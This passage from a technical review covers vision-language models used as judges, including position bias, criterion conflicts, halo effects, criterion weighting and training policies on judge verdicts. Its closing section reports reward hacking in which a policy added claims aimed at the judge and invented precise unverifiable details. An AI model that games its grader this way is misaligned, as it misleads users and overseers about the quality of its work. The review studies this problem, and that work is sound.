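The judge ranks A below the worse model, by 3.6 standard errors over 500 comparisons and by more than 11 over 5,000. Collecting more verdicts makes the wrong ranking look more certain, because the standard error measures only random variation. Users can't detect the error from the judge's accuracy either, since it is 70% in both examples. To find this kind of error, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's separately for each model, or at least for each type of response.

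GenArena's leaderboard may contain such a case. LMArena's human voters placed GPT Image 1 ninth of the 11 models, but GenArena's judge placed it fifth. Without that model, the rank correlation would be about 0.96. A smaller judge, tested on another set of prompts, also ranked GPT Image 1 higher than people did, third of seven models instead of fifth. The judge may be biased toward some feature of the model's images, or the model may be better at GenArena's tasks than at the different prompts LMArena's voters saw.

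The accuracy figures for a single judge are better evidence that comparison helps than the paper's most striking claim, which is that pairwise ranking raised the correlation with LMArena from 0.36 to 0.86. The 0.36 comes from grades that were mostly collected from other papers and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the 0.86 comes from comparisons by Qwen3-VL-8B. Both figures cover only the same seven models.

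### Position bias

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured position bias on VL-RewardBench and its translations into 24 other languages. They ran every pair in both orders and calculated the bias as the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Difference between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 2.5 points |
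| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9% | 36.4 points |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 53.6% | 55.9 points |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 49.5% | 15.8 points |

The 4B and 8B Qwen models have almost the same average accuracy, but the 4B model is much more sensitive to presentation order. It scores about 44% in one order and 80% in the other, while the 8B model scores about 61% and 63%. Testing the 4B model in only one order could make it look much better or worse than its average.

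This measure can miss position bias. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders and appears unbiased. The measure works on VL-RewardBench because the better responses there are mostly in one position in the original order, as the gap of 55.9 points implies. On a second set of pairs, about charts, no open judge had a gap above 6.2 points. Laskar and colleagues conclude that position bias is usually lower on charts, but the better responses may just have been more evenly split between the two positions.

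Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties prevents position bias from favouring any model. But if the judge always picks the first response, every model gets a win rate of 50%, and twice as many verdicts still don't show which model is better. Putting each pair in random order and judging it once requires half as many verdicts. This also prevents position bias from systematically favouring one model, but the individual verdicts remain unreliable.

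Li, Qu and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and make it choose a winner each time, so it can never declare a tie itself. On GenAI-Bench, when the judge could declare ties, it did so for almost 40% of the pairs on which people had a clear preference, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. Forcing it to choose raised that accuracy to 83.9%. The researchers attribute the unnecessary ties to "laziness bias".

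A tie from this judge was a fairly good sign of doubt. When it could call a tie but picked a winner, it was right almost 90% of the time. When forced to choose, it must have been right on only about 75% of the pairs it had previously called ties, assuming its other verdicts stayed the same. Forced choice is sensible for ranking models, because even less reliable verdicts add information. For selecting training pairs, a developer might prefer to allow ties and discard those pairs.

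### Training a judge to ignore position

Kumar, Feng and Tang tried to remove position bias from the judge itself. Their judge, MJ1, describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its descriptions, compares the responses on stated criteria, and then scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed. It describes the images first because VLMs pay less attention to an image as they write more text, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

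The researchers first trained the model to imitate written examples of this reasoning, then used GRPO with a reward made of three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The format reward is at most 0.2, and the other two rewards are each 0 or 1. To calculate the consistency reward, the program swaps the two responses in the prompt and their labels in the model's descriptions, claims and checks. It then deletes the comparison and the scores, and the model rewrites them. If the model ranked A higher before the swap, it should now rank B higher, because B is the same response under a new label.

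Without this reward, the model picked the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was correct equally often. At least one verdict in six was therefore wrong. With the reward, the model picked the two nearly equally often.

Equal numbers don't show that the verdicts are consistent, because a judge could reverse its verdict on many pairs if the reversals went in both directions. The swap also covers only the last two steps, so if the model describes the first image more carefully than the second, that difference carries over into the swapped version. The verdict can then be consistent but unfair. As the paper describes it, the reward is the same for a wrong verdict that stays the same after the swap as for a correct verdict that changes.

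It is also unclear how much the consistency reward contributed to MJ1's accuracy. Training raised the average on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% to 77.0%, but Kumar, Feng and Tang don't report a version trained without this reward. They do report results from prompting the untrained model to follow the five steps. On 500 pairs per task, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% for image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% for reasoning, though the gain on reasoning is small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement must have come from the training, which used 70,000 examples.

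Another experiment suggests that consistency depends partly on the images. The untrained model was most consistent when given the right images, less so with a blank grey square, and least consistent with images from other examples. The researchers reason that accurate descriptions of the wrong scene contradict the responses, while descriptions the model invents for a blank image may happen to fit them. They acknowledge that a model could still learn to write coherent reasoning that ignores the picture.

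### Ranking several responses in one pass

The judge in *You Only Judge Once* reads the image, the question and all the responses together and gives each response a score, without writing any text. It takes each score from the hidden state at the response's last token. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the response people ranked first. If the top-ranked description of the train scores 2 and the other three score 1, 0 and 0, this probability is 0.61. With only two responses, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss for preference pairs. The order of the remaining responses doesn't affect the loss. The developers also tried a loss that uses the full order, but it lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks by one point.

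This design avoids cycles within a single pass, because four scores can always be put in order. Scoring four responses together also took about half as long as scoring them separately when they were about an image, and about a quarter as long when they were about a video. The saving is larger for videos because the video makes up most of the input, and the model processes it only once.

Scoring responses together may also make the judge more accurate. The developers trained two versions on the same 73,000 examples, one that scores all responses together and one that scores them separately. With Molmo2-4B as the base model, joint scoring averaged 64.8% accuracy and separate scoring averaged 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, but separate scoring was better on all three sets of image pairs. The advantage therefore depends heavily on the base model, and there may be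 none for plain pairs.

Joint scoring brings back a form of position bias. A joint-scoring model reads from left to right, so the first response's score can't depend on the other responses, while the last one's can depend on all of them. The developers shuffled the responses during training to discourage the model from relying on position, but this doesn't guarantee the same scores in every order. They tested the judge's accuracy with at most four responses.

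Judges that write text can also rank in one step, with a prompt that shows them all the responses and asks for the best. The same paper compares this with counting wins over all six pairs of four responses, using the 240 image prompts. The result hardly changed for GPT-5 (87.1% with pairs and 87.5% in one step) or LLaVA-Critic (56.3% and 56.7%). Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 60.8% to 67.5% in one step, but R1-Reward dropped from 58.8% to 40.0% and InternVL3-78B from 65.0% to 52.1%. R1-Reward may have done worse because it was trained to compare two responses, although LLaVA-Critic was too. A judge that is good at comparing pairs may therefore not be good at picking from a list.

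### Judging in 25 languages

All accuracy figures so far are for English, except those in the position bias table. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and responses and kept the images the same. One pair describes a dog tied to a bench, and the worse response invents an inscription on the bench, "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected this response in English but preferred it in French, praising the inscription as a correct detail.

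The effect of language varied greatly among the 22 judges. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the hardest language for most judges. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 65.3% to 58.3%, and Gemma-3-27B from 50.2% to 40.1%. Position bias also increased outside English. The average gap between the two orders rose from 11.0 to 14.4 points for the Qwen3-VL models and from 15.8 to 31.2 for the InternVL-3.5 models. The measure's blind spot doesn't affect this comparison, because the pairs and their order were the same in every language.

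Most of the decline probably comes from the judges' weaker command of the language. GPT-5's steady results suggest that the translations preserved the information needed for judging, even in Kazakh. Poor translations could still explain some of the decline, since Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% with a much weaker translator.

Additional training can make a judge model's pairwise rankings more reliable. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on verdicts from a translated version of Multimodal RewardBench. They report a 14% improvement over the original model on a translated version of VL-RewardBench when both models output only a verdict.

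LLaVA-Critic-7B averaged only 49.5% across the languages, probably more because of its output format than the languages themselves. It followed the required format in only 69.3% of cases, and the researchers counted any verdict their program couldn't read as wrong. If all the badly formatted verdicts were unreadable, the model was right in about 71% of the rest. The researchers take the low average as a sign that it generalises poorly, but its score was also low in English, at 50.1%.

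## Judging on several criteria

A single grade or pairwise verdict reduces all of a response's qualities to one result. In a multi-criteria judgement, the judge grades or compares responses separately on each stated quality, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity, and may then combine the results. Suppose a short description of the toy train correctly mentions its four cars but little else, while a long one covers the fence, the building and the potted plants but wrongly mentions six cars. The short description is more accurate and the long one is more complete.

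A judge needs three abilities to handle this well:

- Following a criterion: when the user asks about completeness, the judge should prefer the long description.
- Keeping criteria apart: the wrong number of cars should lower the grade for accuracy but not the grade for clarity.
- Combining criteria: the overall verdict should give each criterion the importance that the user wants.

### Grading against a written rubric

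*Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first open VLM trained to grade responses against criteria that users write. The user's rubric describes the criterion and what each score from 1 to 5 means. In one example, the image is a parody of the Mona Lisa with a dachshund's head, and the criterion is whether the response shows an understanding of the parody and compares it with the original.

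The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4V expanded these to 15,000, three for each of 5,000 images. GPT-4V then wrote two instructions per rubric, a reference answer to each instruction, and five responses meant to deserve the scores 1 to 5. This produced 150,000 responses with written feedback, 30,000 for each score. The even spread avoids the shortage of low grades that may have made other judges lenient. But each score is the one GPT-4V was aiming for, and a response meant to deserve a 2 may be better or worse than that.

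Lee and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, to write feedback before giving a score. They compared the 13-billion-parameter judge with nine human annotators on 45 questions, each with its own handwritten rubric. Its scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.639 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.870 on a set built like the training data, but each figure comes from only 15 questions. It did worse than GPT-4V on VisIT-Bench, which has more charts and other images containing text.

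On a larger set, the researchers measured how well scores correlated with GPT-4V's. On LLaVA-Bench, the correlation was 0.786 for the judge and almost exactly zero for its untrained base model. On VisIT-Bench, the base model did slightly better than the judge (0.597 against 0.574).

Prometheus-Vision reads a reference answer along with the rubric, so it is not a reference-free judge. The reference answer may explain much of its success, since a judge with a rubric and a good answer to compare against can apparently grade well without seeing the image. GPT-4, given another model's caption instead of the image, reached 0.712 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.808 on the set built like the training data, where Prometheus-Vision reached 0.832.

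The tests also provide little evidence of whether the judge follows the particular rubric. A response written to deserve a 2 on one criterion is probably poor in other ways too, so a judge could have done well by grading general quality. Researchers need to test the judge on responses that are better on one criterion and worse on another.

### Does the verdict change with the criterion?

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such responses. Its lead author had also led the work on LLaVA-Critic. It has 299 open-ended prompts, such as requests for captions, and 126 reasoning problems. Each comes with two responses and human verdicts on up to five criteria. For open-ended prompts, the criteria are completeness, use of visual details, absence of invented facts, expressiveness and clarity.

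The researchers started with 3,538 pairs of responses. They removed most pairs whose responses differed greatly in length and kept reasoning pairs only if both answers were right or both were wrong. They also dropped pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality. Nine computer science PhD students then compared the responses on one criterion at a time, three students per pair. The researchers kept a verdict if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third declared a tie.

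In the final set of 1,425 verdicts, 315 of the 425 prompts have a conflict, where one response wins on some criteria and the other on the rest. One of these prompts shows a bottle of beer spilling into a puddle where two women sit as if at a pool. People preferred one description for its humour and for inventing fewer details, and the other for being clearer and more complete.

Each judge was given one criterion per call and told to ignore all others. The table gives percentages for the open-ended prompts, except in the last column. "All right" is the share of prompts on which the judge agreed with people on every criterion. "Conflicts right" is the share of pairs of conflicting criteria on which it got both verdicts right. "Winner varies" is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the judge didn't name the same winner for every criterion.

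| Judge | Single verdicts right | All right | Conflicts right | Winner varies | Conflicts right, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 65.5 | 30.4 | 40.3 | 68.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 54.4 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 36.1 | 25.6 |
| R1-Reward-7B | 55.8 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 45.6 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B | 55.7 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 39.3 | 16.4 |
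| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 45.7 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 43.2 | 22.4 |

Flipping a coin for each criterion would get 25% of the conflicts right. The 7B judges mostly do worse than chance because they tend to pick the same response whatever the criterion. UnifiedReward picked the same response on every criterion for more than 83% of the prompts where people's preference depended on the criterion. Position bias could explain some of this, since a judge that always picks the first response would also pick the same one on every criterion.

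The "all right" column, which the paper emphasises, is harder to interpret. The criteria do not conflict on 31% of the open-ended prompts, so a judge that ignored them but always picked the generally better response would score 31%, about the same as o4-mini.

Training on overall preferences seems to give a judge little of this ability. R1-Reward, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and UnifiedReward are all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All three judge the use of visual details better than the base model does, but only R1-Reward resolved noticeably more conflicts than the base model on open-ended prompts, and none did on reasoning prompts. This is unsurprising for LLaVA-Critic-R1, because its developers removed the criteria from its training data.

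Reasoning before the verdict helped small general-purpose models much more. Turning on the reasoning mode of InternVL3.5-8B, an open VLM, raised the share of conflicts it judged correctly from 25.0% to 32.3% on open-ended prompts and from 28.8% to 39.2% on reasoning prompts. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason beat the ordinary version by 19 points on open-ended prompts and 32 on reasoning prompts. At about 30 billion parameters, the differences were small or mixed.

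Xiong, Ge and colleagues report that open models trail far behind closed ones on conflicts, with InternVL3.5-38B 9.4 points below o4-mini on open-ended prompts. But Qwen3-VL-32B, which they tested in an additional experiment, is within five points of the best closed judge. The gap remains large on reasoning. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### The halo effect

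In psychology, the halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. A judge model shows this effect if it gives a clearly written description of a train a lower score for clarity because the description is inaccurate.

Researchers usually look for the halo effect in the correlations between criteria. If a judge's grades for accuracy and clarity nearly always rise and fall together, one impression may be driving both. But good writers tend to be good at several things, so a perfect judge's grades would correlate too.

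Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, dealt with this problem in a study of 12 text-only judges, which graded 977 Portuguese student essays on five criteria. The raw correlations between criteria averaged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and the human grades had an average of 0.64. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to predict each grade from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. If $e_c$ is the part of the grade on criterion $c$ that the model fails to predict, the measure of halo is

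$$\text{halo} = \text{average of } \operatorname{corr}(e_c, e_d) \text{ over all pairs of criteria } c \ne d$$

A positive value means that a judge that overrates an essay on one criterion tends to overrate it on the others too. The values averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether the judges show more halo than people, because the estimates changed so much with the method. An initial comparison with trained human graders suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli repeated the comparison on the same English essays, the typical judge showed less halo than the human graders.

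Grading each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default. When a single call grades all the criteria, their order also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), another study of text judges, a criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests.

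The closest evidence for judges of images comes from an experiment in which Xiong, Ge and colleagues put all the criteria into one prompt and told four closed models to treat each criterion independently. GPT-4o's share of correctly judged conflicts fell from 44.9% to 26.4% on open-ended prompts and from 55.2% to 34.5% on reasoning prompts. The share of prompts on which the winner varied by criterion fell in seven of eight comparisons (four models on two types of prompt). The pairs were the same as before, so asking about all the criteria at once made the verdicts more alike.

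In one case, a user asks for a man's age as a single decade, along with a description of his hair. One response puts him in his 30s but adds unsupported remarks about period clothing. The other says "late 30s to early 40s" and includes no unsupported details. When o4-mini judged the criteria separately, it preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. When it judged them together, it also counted the two-decade answer as a factual error, and so preferred the first response on both.

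Judging each criterion in a separate call isn't always more accurate. With a joint prompt, GPT-5 got 43.5% of conflicts right on open-ended prompts, up from 38.5%, and 61.6% on reasoning, up from 56.6%. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with twelve judges of text in seven languages. On average, separate calls made little difference to agreement with people, but they reduced it for every judge when the prompt also asked for reasons. Listing all the criteria together may make it clearer what each one is meant to cover.

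Conflicts between criteria may also be less common in ordinary material than in Multi-Crit, which was designed to include many. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons, partly because they declared so many ties. A judge with a strong halo effect can therefore agree with people on most pairs and still be useless to a developer who needs to know whether a model's problem is accuracy or completeness.

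### Choosing and weighting dimensions

A judge that returns only a number has to combine criteria somehow, but its users can't see how. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, tried to make the combination visible without the cost of written reasons. Their judge, VL-MDR, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three small output networks. It uses 21 dimensions, including object counting, object location, geometry and privacy, and computes a score in three steps:

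1. Choose the dimensions. From the hidden state at the end of the question, the judge estimates how relevant each dimension is and keeps the top three.
2. Score each dimension. From the hidden state at the end of the response, it computes a score $s_k$ for each dimension $k$.
3. Weight the scores. From the question again, it computes an importance $u_k$ for each dimension, converts these into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum.

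$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the three chosen dimensions and 0 for the rest, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the judge selects counting, location and attributes for the toy train, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the four-car response scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 after the sigmoid, its total is 0.77. A six-car response with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.48. The weights depend only on the question, so they are the same for both responses and can't be adjusted to favor one.

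Chen, Huang and colleagues drew their training data from 414,000 preference pairs in seven existing datasets. Three large open VLMs picked three dimensions for each question, compared the responses on each, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers kept the 321,000 pairs where the three models agreed with one another and with the original label. The training loss pushes the two responses' scores on a dimension apart when one response is better and pulls them together when the responses tie. VL-MDR can therefore learn from ties, unlike judges trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

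On VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR scored 73.1% overall, with a macro average of 71.8%. It led the next-best open judge by only 0.08 points overall, equivalent to a single pair, and by 0.02 points on the macro average. Its speed is a clearer advantage, as it needed less than half the computing time of UnifiedReward-Think, which nearly matches its macro average by writing out its reasoning. On Multimodal RewardBench, VL-MDR had the highest overall accuracy of the open judges compared, at 69.0%, but scored only 51.2% on safety, where another judge of the same size scored 92.9%.

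The researchers also trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs to see which parts of the design mattered. These are percentages on VL-RewardBench:

| Version | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 64.6 | 60.9 |
| 21 scores, no preference labels per dimension | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| 7 broad dimensions with labels | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| 21 dimensions with labels, none left out | 69.8 | 68.5 |
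| Full VL-MDR | 70.8 | 70.0 |

More than half of the improvement over a single score requires no labels for which response is better on each dimension. Those labels add another two to four points, and choosing which dimensions to keep adds one or two. Keeping three worked best, but the training data also had exactly three per question.

None of these results shows that the scores for individual dimensions are right, because the benchmarks only check the overall winner. The labels may also contain a halo effect. All three dimension verdicts matched the overall verdict in 64.3% of the original pairs. Chen, Huang and colleagues take this as support for the labels' reliability, but a model that based every verdict on a single impression would produce the same pattern.

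The dimensions are also narrower than the criteria people usually care about. They describe what a question is about or which skill it requires, and none covers completeness or clarity. Users also can't add a criterion by describing it, as they can with Prometheus-Vision.

### Who sets the weights

Suppose a judge grades two responses from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and every grade is correct:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double |
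|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| Response B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

B wins 12 to 11 with equal weights, and A wins 16 to 15 if accuracy counts double. Clarity makes no difference because the grades are equal. A is two points ahead on accuracy and B is three points ahead on completeness, so A wins whenever

$$2\,w_{\text{accuracy}} > 3\,w_{\text{completeness}}$$

A wins if accuracy counts more than 1.5 times as much as completeness. Someone captioning a medical scan may well weight accuracy that heavily, while someone who needs an inventory of a room may not.

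Two people can therefore agree on every grade and still disagree about which response is better. If a benchmark's annotators preferred B, a judge that gives accuracy double weight will be marked wrong on this pair even if its grades are all correct. More labels won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the response is for. The result also depends on the grades, and single scores are often off by a point. If the judge gave B a 4 for completeness, equal weights would produce a tie.

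An overall score always reflects some weighting of the criteria, even if nobody chose it. A judge trained on overall preferences gets its weights from the people or models that labelled the pairs. A judge that follows a prompt may weight the criteria differently from what the prompt suggests. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), text judges gave a verdict on each of five criteria, including correctness, safety and style, as well as an overall verdict. Across the models being judged, the style scores were perfectly correlated with the overall scores. The better models may also have had better style, so this doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, but users can't assume that the judges treated the criteria equally.

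*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes a way to weight the criteria for each prompt. A model compares each pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and picks the more important one. If the two answers conflict, neither criterion gets priority. This is more systematic than asking for all the weights at once, but the weights still depend on a model's judgment of what is important to the user.

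A developer can avoid this by having the judge report the grades separately and applying the weights outside the judge. The weights are then visible, and changing them doesn't require running the judge again. Some requirements don't fit into a weighted sum. A user who can't accept invented details, for example, needs a minimum grade for accuracy, because in a weighted sum enough completeness can always make up for an invented detail. If that minimum is 4, response A wins with any weights.

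## Training one model on another model's judgements

Developers can use a judge to train another model, the policy, to write responses that the judge rates highly. In the simplest arrangement, the judge is a separate model whose weights stay fixed during training. The judge's biases do more harm in training than in evaluation. A judge biased towards long answers may put the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard, but when used for training it makes the policy's answers longer. The InternLM team found this when they trained a chat model with a judge built without their length filter.

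### Five responses, twenty comparisons

Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to train LLaVA-OneVision, the open VLM they had built the judge from. They ran three rounds of DPO, each with four steps:

1. The policy writes five responses to each question about an image, with enough randomness in the sampling to make them differ.
2. LLaVA-Critic compares every response with every other in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons per question.
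3. A program combines the results into one score per response. It keeps the responses with the highest and lowest scores and discards the other three.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs for one pass. The updated policy then writes new responses for the next round.

In step 2, the judge gives each ordered pair $(y_i, y_j)$ a relative score $a_{ij}$, which rates $y_j$ with $y_i$ as the yardstick. The combined score of response $i$ is

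$$r_i = \sum_{k \ne i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \ne i} a_{il}$$

The first sum measures how well response $i$ did against the others, and the second measures how well the others did against it. Given how $a_{ij}$ is defined, the second sum has to be subtracted, because a response's score should go down when the others do well against it.

Suppose the policy writes only three descriptions of the toy train. One gives it four cars, one gives no number and one gives it six. Suppose also that the yardstick always counts as 10. The judge's six relative scores might be:

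| Yardstick | Score for "four cars" | Score for no number | Score for "six cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four cars" | – | 8 | 5 |
| No number | 12 | – | 7 |
| "Six cars" | 14 | 11 | – |

Each response's combined score is its column total minus its row total. The four-car description gets 26 − 13 = 13, the one without a number gets 19 − 19 = 0, and the six-car description gets 12 − 25 = −13. DPO would train on the four-car and six-car descriptions. Adding the two totals instead would give 39, 38 and 37, which barely separates the responses.

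The subtraction also removes a simple form of position bias. If the judge added 2 points to whichever response came second, every number in the table would rise by 2. Each column and row total would rise by 4, and the combined scores would stay the same. A preference for a certain style doesn't cancel out, because the judge favors responses in that style in either position.

With five responses, each combined score draws on eight comparisons, and the best and worst responses usually differ more than two random ones. Occasional mistakes by the judge therefore do less harm than in single comparisons. But the scores are only relative, so if all five descriptions get the number of cars wrong, one of them still becomes the preferred response.

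If $y^+$ is the best response and $y^-$ the worst, the standard DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the policy gives to a response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the frozen copy gives to it, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with each response's score replaced by how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the frozen copy. The judge's margin does not appear in the loss, so a win by 26 points counts the same as a win by one.

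### What the trained judge added

Xiong and colleagues repeated the training with other judges in place of LLaVA-Critic. They tried GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision itself without any training as a judge, and the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which an earlier project had trained on human preferences. The table shows how the 7B policy scored after three rounds with each judge. The first four benchmarks test conversation about images, and higher scores are better on all six.

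| Judge used in training | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | Video descriptions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| Untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
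| GPT-4o | 100.6 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 86.4 | – | 3.79 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B did better than the LLaVA-RLHF reward model on five of six benchmarks. It did worse on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented details. MMHal-Bench comes from the same paper as the reward model, which may have given that model an advantage. With the 72B policy and judge, LLaVA-Critic led on all six benchmarks, by margins from 0.01 points on video descriptions to 4.8 on WildVision-Bench.

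These results don't show that AI feedback is better than human feedback. Even the untrained LLaVA-OneVision beat the human-trained reward model on four of the six benchmarks, so the advantage may come from a newer base model. LLaVA-Critic's training data also came partly from people, and included LLaVA-RLHF's human preferences. The questions for DPO came from LLaVA-RLHF too, so the judge had probably been trained on many of them, though not with these responses.

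More surprisingly, the untrained judge produced between 82% and 95% of LLaVA-Critic's improvement on five of the benchmarks. The trained judge was far ahead only on video descriptions, where the whole gain was 0.12 points. Training had made the judge clearly better at matching human preferences, but this made little difference to the policy. Xiong and colleagues tried the untrained judge only at 7B. The untrained 72B judge agrees with people much better than the 7B one does, so training it might add even less.

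A weak judge may be enough because the best-and-worst selection averages out many of its errors. Another possible explanation is that nearly all judges prefer fuller answers and the benchmarks give those answers higher scores. In the paper's example, the 72B policy answers a question about how different audiences might interpret a Mona Lisa with a dog's face. It writes one paragraph of about 110 words before training, and about 220 words in six paragraphs afterwards, covering internet memes and copyright as well as art lovers and dog owners. The second answer is arguably better, but Xiong and colleagues don't report average lengths, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from writing more.

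The gains were also uneven on an older policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training on LLaVA-Critic's preferences raised its LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 63.4 to 73.5 but its MMHal-Bench score only from 1.94 to 2.07, so judging whole responses seems to have improved conversation more than truthfulness. RLAIF-V, a method that combines judgements of single sentences, raised the MMHal-Bench score to 3.04, but it used 33,800 questions, compared with 9,400 for LLaVA-Critic. It also lowered the policy's scores on some other tests, including MM-Vet, which fell from 31.1 to 26.7.

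A developer can also use the judge after training. When LLaVA-Critic-7B picked the best of five responses from the trained 7B policy, the LLaVA-Wilder score rose from 71.6 to 74.8. This gain was nearly as large as the one from the three rounds of DPO.

### GPT models as teacher and examiner

GPT-4o generated the scores and explanations that LLaVA-Critic learned from, and GPT models grade at least four of the six benchmarks. LLaVA-Critic's training data also included the grading instructions from those four. A policy trained on LLaVA-Critic's preferences could therefore have learned to produce responses that GPT models score highly, including through any bias toward length or confident wording that people don't share. Scores from GPT graders would then rise whether or not the responses were better.

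The LLaVA-RLHF reward model provides a partial check because it learned from human preferences. It produced 66% to 81% of LLaVA-Critic's gain on five benchmarks and a larger gain than LLaVA-Critic on MMHal-Bench, so most of the improvement doesn't require a judge taught by GPT-4o. LLaVA-Critic's additional gain is harder to trust, because a preference shared with the graders could explain it. People and GPT models may also both prefer long answers, in which case some of the gain from either reward model would reflect length rather than quality.

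Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the grader only has to recognise the right option. The policy's scores on these tests hardly changed. The 7B model went from 80.8 to 80.3 on MMBench and from 61.7 to 62.3 on MMStar, and the 72B model's scores changed by similarly small amounts. Xiong and colleagues see this as a sign that the training preserved the policy's general abilities, but it also suggests that the policy didn't get better at understanding images. Its responses may still have become clearer or more complete, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. To find out, researchers would have to show people responses from before and after training without saying which was which, and Xiong and colleagues report no such comparison.

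### Answers written for the judge

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Iterative DPO leaves less opportunity for this than GRPO and similar methods, because the judge scores a new set of responses only once per round instead of scoring new responses throughout training. If the judge gives an extra point for a certain phrase, training makes that phrase more common, and the judge keeps rewarding it.

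In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open VLMs of the same name, using reinforcement learning on 600,000 questions. Most of the questions have answers that a program can check, such as a number in a chart. For captions and other open-ended requests, they used Qwen3-32B as the judge, an open text-only model that can't see the image. It compares the VLM's answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10. In one pass over the training set, with eight answers per question, the judge scores up to about 670,000 answers.

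A version trained without the open-ended tasks gave terse answers to everything, and its average on three tests of open-ended responses fell from 64.8 to 26.8. Better instructions raised the average to 47.7, and adding the open-ended tasks raised it to 70.6. There is again some overlap between the judges used in training and testing, since Sarch and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B for evaluations that needed a text judge. However, of the three open-ended tests, their model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained most on MMIFEval, which tests verifiable instructions and so depends less on a judge's preferences.

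In preliminary runs, the policy began to add remarks meant for the judge. These included a closing claim that one answer "satisfies all requirements", a claim that another documented every distinguishable visual element, and an explanation of why a third was not in a box. The policy also invented precise details, such as a "15px vertical gap between username and password fields" and exact colour codes and font sizes that nobody could reliably determine from a screenshot.

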